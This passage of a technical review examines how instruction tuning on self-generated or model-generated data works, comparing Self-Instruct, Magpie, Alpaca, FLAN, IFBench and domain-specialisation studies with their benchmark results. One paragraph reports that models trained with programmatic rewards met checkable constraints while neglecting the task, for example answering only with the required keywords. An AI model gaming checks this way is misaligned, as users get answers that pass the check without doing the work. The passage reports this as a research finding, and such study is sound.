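| T5-LM (11 billion parameters), untrained | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written prompts for existing datasets | 37.9 |
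| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct and the benchmark's training tasks | 51.6 |

OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT-001 from GPT-3 using private user data and human annotations, so it is striking that a model trained on tasks it generated from 175 seed tasks scored within a point of it. Training on the benchmark's own human-written training tasks produced a much higher score, 49.5, although none of them was a test task. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to the similar style and formatting of the training and test tasks.

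A human evaluation supports that explanation, because it reversed the models' order. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions for practical uses such as email, social media and programming, and two of them rated the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The self-trained GPT-3 did far better than the GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's tasks, and was only 5% behind InstructGPT-001 if answers with minor flaws count as acceptable. The raters agreed well on which answers were acceptable (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the same group had also written many of the seeds, so both sets may reflect similar ideas about what users ask for.

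### Learning to stop

Before instruction tuning, GPT-3 usually responded to the benchmark with irrelevant and repetitive text, and did not stop when it should have. The researchers let it write up to 1,024 tokens and used no special marker to cut it off. Extra text greatly lowers a ROUGE-L score. If the correct answer is one word, and the model writes it and then adds 99 others, the score is $2/(1+100)$, or about 2 out of 100. A model could therefore give many correct answers and still score 6.8, as GPT-3 did. T5-LM, which is about sixteen times smaller and was also not instruction-tuned, scored 25.7, another sign that GPT-3's low score didn't reflect its abilities.

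*Super-NaturalInstructions* reports that the original GPT-3 scored 45.0 when the prompt contained the task definition and two worked examples, which is higher than the 39.9 that Self-Instruct's self-trained model scored zero-shot. Anyone who could supply two examples could therefore already get most of what the training brought out. The size of the five-point gap is less reliable, since the two teams ran GPT-3 separately and may have cut off its answers differently.

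The other reference point is a trivial method that copies the answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. It scored 28.5. It doesn't attempt the task, but its answers have the right form and length. The rise from 6.8 to 28.5 would be about two thirds of the gain from Self-Instruct. This is only a rough estimate of how much form alone contributes, since a zero-shot student has to work out the form from the definition, which takes some understanding of the instruction. The remaining 11 points suggest that the student was also doing some of the tasks.

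In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) show how much it matters that the answers in training data stop when they are complete. They trained T5-LM on 2,000 generated examples and varied which model wrote them. When the original GPT-3 wrote the tasks and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the answers, T5-LM scored 44.2 on tasks from the same benchmark. When the original GPT-3 also wrote the answers, they often began correctly and then ran on into repetition or tangents. T5-LM trained on those answers scored 4.1, far below the 24.3 it scored without this training in the paper's main test.

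The same GPT-3 could write usable answers for Self-Instruct, probably because of the prompt. In Self-Instruct, the prompt contained worked examples with "Task:" before each new task, and the software cut off GPT-3's text as soon as "Task:" appeared again. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the instruction, the input and any limits on the answer. If this explanation is right, the self-trained model learned to stop from a convention that the researchers had chosen. That convention adds very little outside information, but it could account for a large share of the score.

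### Distance between the training and test tasks

A high score on "unseen" tasks means less if the training data contained similar tasks. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compared each seed instruction with the most similar instruction in each test set. The average ROUGE-L similarity was 0.21 for the benchmark and 0.34 for the practical instructions. One seed instruction, "answer the following question", also appeared word for word among the practical instructions, though with different questions.

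These figures make direct copying from the seeds an unlikely explanation, but word overlap can't detect the same task in different words, as the clinic's two instructions show. The comparison also covers only the 175 seeds, whereas the model trained on more than 52,000 generated instructions, some of which could be much closer to the tests. One seed task is to judge whether a document supports a claim, which is a form of logical entailment. Under the strict definition that Wei and colleagues used for FLAN, entailment tasks would therefore no longer count as unseen.

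On the benchmark, the gain levelled off after a few hundred instructions. Donoway and colleagues' toy models suggest that both elicitation and surface copying would produce such an early plateau. On the practical instructions, quality kept improving until the training set reached about 16,000 instructions. The smallest training set in that comparison contained only the 175 seeds, so the generated tasks improved quality beyond what the seeds alone achieved.

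The longer improvement on the practical instructions is harder to explain as learning a single answer format. Learning formats may still explain part of it, because those instructions called for many kinds of output, including tables, code and equations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark score stopped rising because their generated tasks were unlike typical research tasks.

### Success with faulty answers

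One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 generated examples. In 92% of them, the instruction described a valid task, and in 79% the input was suitable. The answer was acceptable in only 58%, and all the parts were valid in 54%. In one bad answer, GPT-3 responded to "What is your salary?" with a few lines of code that return a variable called "salary". The check may have been lenient, since an explanation of how to tie shoelaces passed even though it ends with wrapping the lace around the shoe and never mentions a bow.

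These errors are probably less harmful in self-training than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues generated each answer by having GPT-3 pick its most likely word at every step, so most of the wrong answers were GPT-3's best guesses rather than random errors. The student started with the same weights and would presumably have made many of the same mistakes without training. Training on these mistakes reduces its accuracy only slightly, and it still learns to respond directly.

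That can't be the whole explanation, however. Honovich and colleagues found that only 56.5% of their generated examples were correct, and their student model did well even though a different model wrote the data. They argue that faulty examples still carry useful information. In one example, the instruction called for a list of countries and capitals as input, but the input was a clue about a capital on two continents. The answer given was Istanbul, which does lie on two continents but is not Turkey's capital.

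Correct answers still mattered. When Wang and colleagues had a later, stronger InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, the student did 10% better in the human evaluation. The rewritten answers may also have been better in style, so correctness may not explain all of the improvement. The error rate weakens the idea that the student learned the right rule for each task from the data, since many examples gave a wrong rule or none. But it doesn't distinguish elicitation from surface copying. To do that, researchers would have to scramble the answers or leave out the instructions.

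### Data from fifteen seeds

Honovich and colleagues used only 15 seed examples from the benchmark's training tasks, divided into five sets of three. They showed an instruction-tuned GPT-3 one set at a time and had it write a fourth example, which produced 68,478 examples in total. They found 117 different kinds of task in a sample of 200, so the small number of seeds didn't limit the model to a few kinds of task.

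An 11-billion-parameter T5-LM trained on 64,000 of these examples scored 51.9 on the benchmark. The same model trained on 64,000 human-written examples from the benchmark scored 54.0. On LMentry, a test of basic language abilities from outside the benchmark, the model trained on generated examples scored higher, at 42.0 compared with 34.6.

To test how much the choice of seeds mattered, Honovich and colleagues also trained a separate student on data from each set of seeds. Four of the five students scored between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth scored 41.9. The fifth set differed mainly in its layout. Every example had a field for constraints on the answer, such as "True or False", but only one of that set's three seeds filled it in. As a result, 1,376 of the 2,000 examples generated from that set had no constraints, compared with between 28 and 880 for the other sets. Removing the field from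 all the data lowered the score to 41.7. The subjects of the seeds therefore seem to have mattered very little, while this feature of their layout changed the score by about five points.

To make the students less dependent on the seeds' format, Honovich and colleagues also had a model reword the instructions in a freer style and added the new versions to the training data. The LMentry score rose from 42.0 to 50.7, and accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks in their original wording rose from 16.0% to 28.1%. On the benchmark that supplied the seeds, the score fell from 51.9 to 49.3. The researchers conclude that the student had relied too much on the seeds' format, which helped on tests in that format and hurt on others. This is good evidence of surface copying, since the style of 15 examples had passed through 64,000 others into the student. The student had also learned something more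 general, since it did better than untrained T5-LM on every test.

### Data without seeds

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used no seed examples. Chat models train on conversations in which a fixed marker precedes each user message. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only this marker. The model then generated a message that a user might send, and in a second step answered it.

In the most relevant comparison, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 100,000 examples with Magpie and another 100,000 with Self-Instruct, then trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on each set. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges which of two answers is better, the student trained on Magpie data beat GPT-4 Turbo in 20.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 7.2% for the student trained on Self-Instruct data. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the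 win rates were 15.7% and 4.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seeds, because they found that its instructions mostly followed the seeds' patterns and lacked diversity.

The seeds probably limited the instructions, but they may also have affected the answers. Self-Instruct puts worked examples in the prompt when the model answers, and the answers in those examples are mostly short. A chat model that imitates them will write worse answers than it would on its own. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the instructions from Magpie and had another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, write the answers. They describe Qwen2-7B-Instruct as comparable to Llama-3-8B-Instruct or slightly weaker, yet the student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 22.7% to 15.0%. They call this a slight drop and conclude that the method depends little on which model writes the answers. But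 a loss of a third is not slight, and it suggests that some of the advantage over Self-Instruct also came from the answers.

Magpie also relies on examples, though they come from the model's earlier training rather than the prompt. Llama-3-Instruct had already trained on more than 10 million examples, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it retains an implicit memory of the instructions among them. The method therefore shows that a developer can do without seeds when the model has already trained on enough instructions. It wouldn't help a developer whose only model is an original GPT-3, which has no such marker.

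Without any guidance, the model wrote few reasoning tasks, and students did badly at mathematics. One scored 47.9% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 71.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues then generated 150,000 more tasks in mathematics, code and reasoning by describing a specialised assistant in the system prompt, still without examples. Adding these raised the score to 63.1%. (All three scores are with five worked examples in the test prompt.)

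A description can therefore replace seeds for steering a chat model towards a target domain. The clinic could describe an assistant that handles a doctor's correspondence and get plausible patient messages. But the description would contain even less information about what the receptionist considers urgent than three labelled messages would.

### Self-training and copying a stronger model

A model trained on a stronger model's output can improve for a different reason than one trained on its own. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reused the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct, but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples and trained Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 in 89.

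This result provides little evidence about whether models can learn from their own examples. Unlike the student in Self-Instruct, Alpaca could gain information that its starting weights lacked, because its teacher had been through much more training. It is also unclear how much of the teacher's knowledge Alpaca gained. Its answers were typically short, like the teacher's, but it made up facts more often than the teacher did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. Alpaca may have learned its teacher's style more fully than its knowledge, and comparing short answers may not reveal the difference.

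The table shows how the four studies differ in this respect.

| Study | Seeds | Model that wrote the data | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | GPT-3, base | The same model |
| Honovich and colleagues | 15 | GPT-3, instruction-tuned | T5-LM, an unrelated base model |
| Taori and colleagues | 175 | text-davinci-003, instruction-tuned | LLaMA 7B, an unrelated base model |
| Xu and colleagues | None | Llama-3-Instruct (8B or 70B) | Llama-3-8B, base |

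Only the first row is strictly self-training. In the last row, the 8-billion-parameter teacher and the student share their pretraining, but the teacher was also trained on millions of instructions. A student that imitates it can gain some of the benefit of that training without the original data. This is useful to a developer, but the student still depends indirectly on human-written instructions from an outside source.

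### Seeds and generated instructions in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still use seeds but have the model do more work before it writes a task. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) gave a model two seed questions at a time and had it reason step by step before writing a new question and its answer. The seeds were 893 difficult questions with answers a program could check. The researchers then trained a student model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions.

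| Training questions | Number | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 |
| Seeds, with answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 893 | 44.6 |
| Generated without reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Generated without reasoning, answers with reasoning | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| Both generated with reasoning | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| Both generated with reasoning, then filtered | 2,926 | 57.2 |

Training on 5,000 questions generated in the plain Self-Instruct style gave slightly worse results than training on the 893 seed questions used to generate them. Adding reasoning changed the result, which fits the theory that computation can make existing information more usable.

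To filter the data, the researchers have the model answer each generated question several times, and they discard the question if the most common answer differs from the one the model wrote with it. The teacher in this table was Qwen3-4B, a further-trained version of the student, so the data weren't strictly self-generated. But the methods ranked similarly when the base model wrote the data itself.

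Yu and colleagues compared generated instructions for general requests with real ones from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote its own answers, and a separate reward model picked better and worse ones for it to learn from. Its average win rate against strong models rose from 27.1% before training to 46.8% with human instructions, 47.4% with plain Self-Instruct and 53.9% with Self-Instruct with reasoning. The model's own instructions were thus at least as useful as people's, provided that a separate reward model rated the answers.

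Developers of larger open models mostly report that they instead take tasks from people or public datasets and answers from other strong models. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the developers took real users' prompts from a public collection of chats and had Qwen3-235B answer them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for mathematics, science and coding. The developers varied some of the queries by adding random personas, which are descriptions of invented people.

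*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the training mix for Olmo 3, which has about 2.1 million examples in its supervised stage. WildChat supplied 302,406 of them, and about 220,000 were mathematics problems written with personas. A set called Self-Talk supplied 5,000 of the about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers at the next stage.

Seeds also remain common in data for particular domains, but these datasets use far more than three or 175. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models expanded a collection of mathematics and science questions over several rounds. Anyone who distributes a model trained on it must also comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, a kind of legal obligation that self-generated data avoids.

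For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA took seed instructions for terminal tasks from several public datasets. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote further tasks and carried them out in a live terminal, producing about 370,000 conversations. The terminal's responses are an outside signal, which the information limit allows. Later in the same pipeline, Nemotron trains on its own answers with guidance from specialised teacher models.

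This practice is weak evidence against self-generated data, because developers with access to stronger teachers have little reason to do without them, and these reports don't compare the two approaches. It does make Self-Instruct's original result hard to reproduce. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its base model was trained on instruction data in a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. About 6% of that stage's 100 billion tokens came from two instruction collections, Flan and Tulu 3. A base model like this would probably start well above GPT-3's score of 6.8. If it then improved by training on its own tasks, it might only be recovering what it had learned from those collections.

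## Experiments that vary the number and wording of training tasks

In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 trained on new tasks, new wordings and new examples at once, so the result can't show which of these improved its answers to unseen instructions. Other researchers varied the amount of just one of these and measured the effect on tasks outside the training data. In most of their experiments, adding new kinds of task helped more than adding examples of old ones. But nearly all of these experiments used data that the trained model hadn't written, so they are only indirect evidence about self-generated data.

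Three numbers help in comparing these experiments. If a training set has $T$ tasks, $W$ wordings of each task's instruction and $S$ examples for each wording, its size is

$$N = T \times W \times S$$

The clinic's 5,000 messages all come with one instruction for one task, so $T = W = 1$ and $S = 5{,}000$. If a developer adds tasks while keeping $N$ fixed, they have to reduce $W$ or $S$. If $N$ grows along with $T$, the improvement could come from either the extra tasks or the extra data.

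### Task groups and templates in FLAN

In an early experiment from 2021, Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on between one and seven groups of tasks and tested it on three other groups (logical entailment, commonsense reasoning and questions to answer from memory). The average score on the three test groups rose as they added training groups, except when they added sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing. The score had not levelled off at seven groups. They added the groups with the most tasks first, so the number of datasets rose too. Because the order was fixed, the experiment also can't show which group helped most.

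In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues kept all seven groups and trained on either one dataset per group or up to four, with one, four or ten instruction templates per dataset. Using more datasets improved performance on the left-out groups by almost 10% on average. Using more templates made very little difference with one dataset per group and none with four. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten templates per dataset to keep the model from depending on any one wording.

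Training on several wordings of each instruction seems most likely to help when someone rewords the instruction for a task the model has already trained on. The tests didn't measure this, because they used only types of task that the model had never trained on. They measured transfer to new tasks, so they don't show that varied wordings are useless.

### Rewriting strings with new rules

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used an artificial task to control the number of instructions exactly. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the first match in an input. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small networks from scratch on one million examples, varied the number of different rules, and tested the networks on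 100,000 examples with new rules.

Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change came suddenly at around 400 rules, although *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a later version of the study, puts the minimum at 500. A likely explanation is that a network can memorise a few hundred rules, but must learn the general procedure of reading a rule and carrying it out when there are more.

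In a variant, some rules didn't match the input, and the network had to return the input unchanged. Networks trained on few rules always returned the input unchanged, even when the rule matched. If half the test cases had needed no change, such a network would have scored 50% without ever applying a rule. A score could mislead the clinic in the same way, because if 60% of its messages are about appointments, a student that always answers "appointment" is right 60% of the time.

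Training on many rules wasn't enough if the rules were all alike. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on rules whose strings followed a strict pattern, such as repeating every letter ("aaabbbccc"), repeating a whole sequence ("abcabc") or mirroring one. Networks trained on a single pattern scored zero on rules with looser patterns or none. Mixing the first two patterns didn't help, but mixing all three did, provided there were more than 500 rules. Self-generated tasks could have the same problem, since a model could write thousands of differently worded instructions that all share some feature of the seeds, and a filter for word overlap wouldn't detect the similarity.

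In practice, training sets are also uneven, with many examples of a few tasks and few of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues skewed a set of 1,000 rules this way, accuracy on new rules fell steeply. Skewing sets of 10,000 or 100,000 rules barely affected accuracy. Their explanation is that the rarest rules hardly appear in a skewed set, so a network nominally trained on 1,000 rules may effectively train on fewer than 500. A model that keeps inventing the same few tasks would therefore have to generate many more in total to reach the same variety.

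The study also varied the inputs separately from the rules. Test inputs contained the string to be replaced between one and 20 times, while training inputs contained either a fixed number of occurrences or a mixture. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Occurrences in each training input | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
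| 15 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| Mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

Varied inputs raised accuracy from almost zero to 62% with 500 rules, but made no difference with 200. More rules and more varied inputs could therefore partly replace each other, but only above some minimum number of rules.

None of these thresholds carries over directly to a language model, which has already seen many instructions in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When trained on few instructions, the model again handled only the cases that needed no change. With 9,000 instructions in this test, halving the number of examples for every instruction did no harm, but performance fell when the same total cut was spread unevenly across instructions.

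The clinic's training data has only one instruction, which puts it at the far left of any curve plotted against the number of training tasks. An instruction-tuned model can already follow instructions, but it might learn to ignore this one, as some of Snell and colleagues' student models largely ignored their task numbers.

### Replacing narrow data with general instructions

*Only-IF* (2024), by the same three researchers, used real training data. They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on 20,000 examples and replaced some of the programming tasks with general instructions from Alpaca. The average score on two coding tests and their stricter versions was 64.2% with programming tasks alone, 67.1% with 2,000 general instructions and 64.5% with 5,000. A model trained on 75,000 programming tasks scored 66.4%, so replacing 2,000 programming tasks with general instructions raised the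 score more than adding 55,000 programming tasks.

The averages make the effect look more certain than it is. The score rose from 62.2% to 68.3% on HumanEval but fell from 75.7% to 75.4% on the other test. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise there is a difference of ten problems.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Mistral-7B on mathematics, programming and logic problems and used IFEval to test how precisely it followed instructions. The score was 25.3% with 20,000 examples, 24.0% with 40,000, 22.0% with 60,000 and 24.7% with 80,000, so quadrupling the data did not raise it. When half of the 20,000 examples came from OpenOrca, a broader collection of instructions, the score was 43.9%. With Alpaca instead of OpenOrca, it was 36.4%.

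Variety may not fully explain this, because OpenOrca and Alpaca differ from the original dataset in other ways. For example, they may contain more instructions like those in IFEval. The seven-point difference between OpenOrca and Alpaca suggests that the content of the added data matters too.

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selecting a smaller, better set of examples improved models on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on the full dataset consistently did better. The paper concludes that following instructions depends more on coverage and scale than on the quality of the examples. But a smaller subset has fewer kinds of instruction as well as fewer examples, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' apparently opposite conclusion about quantity if the discarded examples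 contained kinds of instruction that the rest lacked.

### New wordings of familiar instructions

A receptionist might well reword the clinic's instruction after training. The losses that Sun and colleagues measured with unfamiliar wordings differed greatly between types of task, which the averages don't show. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, no model lost more than 2.2 points. On tasks with several possible categories, the type closest to the clinic's, Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% and Alpaca-13B from 36.7% to 22.7%, while the other three models lost at most 3.5 points.

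Alpaca's losses are weak evidence that training on generated tasks makes a model more sensitive to wording. Alpaca is the only one of these model families that trained on such tasks, but it also started from a different pretrained model, and the study wasn't designed to compare training data. Among versions of Flan-T5 (a smaller model trained on a later collection of FLAN tasks), the gap between familiar and unfamiliar wordings didn't shrink as model size increased from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

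*Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) objects that earlier comparisons of this kind used different inputs for familiar and unfamiliar wordings, so harder inputs could have caused part of the drop in performance. This objection applies less to Sun and colleagues, who tested both kinds of wording on the same benchmark tasks.

Sun and colleagues found that including a single worked example in the prompt made Flan-T5 slightly less sensitive to new wordings, and FLAN's scores also varied less between templates when the prompt contained examples. The clinic's teacher sees examples in its prompt but its student doesn't, so a student that matches its teacher under the original instruction could still do worse when someone rewords it.

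Training on more wordings of instructions made a model less accurate in Sun and colleagues' experiment. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the training data and fine-tuned all of the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on the paraphrases. Its accuracy with unfamiliar wordings on the BIG-bench tasks fell from 51.9% to 42.3%. They then froze the weights, trained only a short series of vectors placed before the prompt, and added a penalty whenever two wordings of an instruction led to different predictions for the same input. Flan-T5's accuracy rose to 53.7%, and Alpaca-7B's rose from 42.9% to 46.6%. Without the penalty, the vectors had almost no effect, so the improvement came from training the model to treat two wordings alike rather than just showing it both. The clinic could apply a similar penalty to its own messages.

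The problem persists in newer models, as *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* found.

### New constraints on the answer

Many instructions include constraints, such as "answer only with yes or no", that a short program can check. The IFEval test has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test of 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints.

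Overfitting probably explains only part of the gap, because the new constraints are also harder. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and the researchers looked for challenging cases. So even a model that had never seen either set might do worse on IFBench.

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments avoids this problem by keeping the test fixed. They trained some models on the same types of constraint as in the test, but with numbers from a different range. For example, a limit on sentences might be between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the tested range. Models trained on a wider range that included the tested one did as well as those models or better. So a model learned more from varied numbers even for a single constraint.

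Pyatkin and colleagues also left categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out constraints on capital letters or on format barely changed the IFEval score, while leaving out length or keywords lowered it the most. The small effect of leaving out the first two is only weak evidence of transfer from the remaining categories, because the model had less to learn about them. Before training, it already met 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on capital letters, compared with 68.6% of those on length. *VerIF* (2025) gives better evidence of transfer. Its training covered five types of constraint and improved performance on most of the types in IFEval, including some it hadn't covered, though performance on the covered types improved more.

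To narrow the gap on IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more training constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, using programs to check each answer. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The gap between the two tests shrank only from about 56 points to 48. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than using at most three, although neither test uses more than three.

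Some of this improvement came from satisfying the constraints while neglecting the task itself. When a prompt asked for the best price for a shop's flowers and also required certain keywords, one trained model just repeated the keywords. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Adding a reward for general quality raised it to 31.6%, but IFBench accuracy was then only 30%, so most of the gain on new constraints was lost.

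Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in *LIFT* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFTrain. IFBench accuracy rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but scores fell slightly on two tests that also measure content, from 39.2% to 37.4% and from 32.4% to 31.6%. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. The tasks in their own training data call for whole documents, and the reward depends on the required content as well as the form. Training on this data avoided the collapse and raised the score on their own test from 42.3% to 82.2%, but the gains on the two outside tests were less than one point each.

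Another of their experiments varied the kind of instruction while keeping the amount of data the same. Constraints of one kind applied to a section of the document, and constraints of the other kind applied to the whole answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 60.4% on whole-answer constraints before training, 80.5% after training only on section constraints, and 89.6% after training on a mixture. Much of the skill transferred between the two kinds, but replacing half of the data of one kind with data of the other still helped.

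Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which created the test, reported 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. By November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3. IFBench is no longer a clean test of unseen constraints, because it and similar training data have been public since 2025.

The rankings also differ from those for general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on a broad index of capabilities in May, but Gemini scored 77.1% on IFBench and Claude no more than 58.6%. Models evidently don't automatically follow instructions more precisely as they get better at other things. Models from 2026 still have trouble with some kinds of constraints. In Goldstein and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when constraints applied to sections and 71% when they applied to the whole answer.

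### The number of seeds

Few experiments vary the number of seeds while keeping the amount of training data fixed. *DataEvolver* (2026) uses seed examples to guide the format and quality of training data. It reduced the seeds from 20 to five and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples both times. Performance dropped moderately on some tasks, but on six of seven benchmarks the model with five seeds still did better than one trained by plain fine-tuning. This fits Honovich and colleagues' finding that the seeds' layout mattered more than their subjects, since a handful of examples can specify a layout. But DataEvolver's seeds aren't the main source of variety, so the result may not hold for a model that invents all of its tasks from three examples.

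A developer could separate the effects of varying the messages, the wording and the tasks with a fairly small experiment. The clinic's model could write three sets of 5,000 examples: one instruction with 5,000 messages, ten wordings of that instruction with 500 messages each, and ten different tasks with 500 messages each. The clinic would then train a student on each set and test it on the original instruction, a reworded one and a new task such as drafting a reply. Wei and colleagues came close to this design by varying datasets and templates separately, as did Zhang and colleagues by varying rules and inputs separately. Neither study used data the model had written itself.

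## Studies that specialise a model to one domain

Several research groups have specialised a model to a single domain, such as biomedicine, starting from a handful of examples. The trained models usually do much better in their domain, even without examples in the prompt. But nearly all of the tests use tasks that already appeared in the starting examples or the training data, so they are weak evidence that the models can follow new instructions in the domain. In some of the studies, written rules or real documents also supplied far more information than the starting examples did.

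### Biomedicine and finance from 80 or 90 seeds

*Self-Specialization* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match to the clinic's procedure. The researchers had MPT-30B, a base model with 30 billion parameters, write 5,000 biomedical examples and then trained it on them. They did the same for finance with the smaller LLaMA-2 7B. They had 80 seeds for biomedicine and 90 for finance. Each generation prompt contained three seeds chosen at random and an instruction to write 20 varied tasks from the domain, each with an input. The model answered its own tasks in a separate step.

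The researchers tested each student on ten datasets from its domain. The tasks included answering questions about medical research, marking the names of diseases in a text and judging the sentiment of financial headlines. Scores are in F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and, like ROUGE-L, rises with overlap with the reference answer and falls with extra words. In the table, the second row for each domain leaves out the two datasets with the largest zero-shot gains.

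| Datasets | Original model, no examples | Student, no examples | Original model, five examples | Student, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, all ten | 25.15 | 36.63 | 30.18 | 48.41 |
| Biomedicine, eight | 24.4 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 44.5 |
| Finance, all ten | 19.34 | 33.87 | 33.14 | 46.00 |
| Finance, eight | 18.5 | 27.8 | 33.0 | 41.3 |

The zero-shot gain in biomedicine, about 11.5 points, comes mostly from two datasets. On BioASQ-Yesno, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 21.2 to 85.3. On Medical Drugs, where the model judges whether a comment about a drug is positive, negative or neutral, it rose from 35.0 to 65.8. Without these two, the gain is about 2.5 points. The gain in finance is more evenly spread, and is still 9.3 points without the two datasets that contributed most.

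Random guessing should score about 50 on yes-or-no questions. Kang and colleagues explain that MPT-30B scored lower because it often wrote something other than yes or no. The student must have chosen the right answer fairly often to reach 85.3, but the original model may already have been able to do so. The researchers defend counting these responses as failures, since a user who asks for a yes or no has little use for anything else. This is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but it makes the average a poor measure of biomedical expertise.

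The original model scores higher when its prompt includes five of the seeds. Across all ten biomedical datasets, the student without examples still scored higher than it did (36.6 against 30.2), but across the eight remaining datasets the student scored lower (26.9 against 35.2). Most of this deficit comes from HoC, where the model sorts texts about cancer into ten standard categories. Five examples raised the original model's HoC score from 2.4 to 62.8, whereas training raised it only to 6.0. The examples probably show how to write the categories, which the student hadn't retained even though five of its seeds came from HoC.

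On some tasks, training made examples in the prompt more useful instead of unnecessary. On NCBI, a test of marking disease names, training lowered the score without examples from 18.5 to 14.4 but raised the score with five examples from 18.0 to 46.5. A model trained on more than 140,000 human-labelled biomedical examples scored 80.9. Some of the remaining gap may come from labelling conventions that a model can't work out from medical knowledge, such as NCBI's exclusion of organism names like "human".

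The largest loss was on ConvFinQA, where the model answers a series of questions about tables in financial reports. The zero-shot score fell from 15.7 to 5.3. The researchers attribute this to poor coverage, because at most 2% of the generated data resembled ConvFinQA, and the data contained too few tables and too little numerical reasoning. ConvFinQA had supplied 8 of the 90 seeds, about 9%, so generation reduced its share. Poor coverage explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a fall of two thirds. The student may have learned a way of answering from the other tasks that didn't suit this one.

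### The sources of the gain

In *Self-Specialization*, the teacher had examples in its prompt only when it invented tasks. When it answered them, its prompt contained only the task and an instruction to respond as an expert in the domain. The researchers left the examples out because randomly chosen ones would often not have matched the task. The study therefore doesn't test whether a student can learn to reproduce the effect of a few-shot prompt on the answers. Because the teacher's and student's prompts were so similar, the theory of self-training would predict only a modest gain from the answers, mostly through sharpening.

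The seeds improved the model more directly, because the researchers also trained on them. The zero-shot average rose sharply with the first 100 training examples, most of which were seeds. It then rose more slowly until the training set reached about 5,000 examples, so the generated examples also helped.

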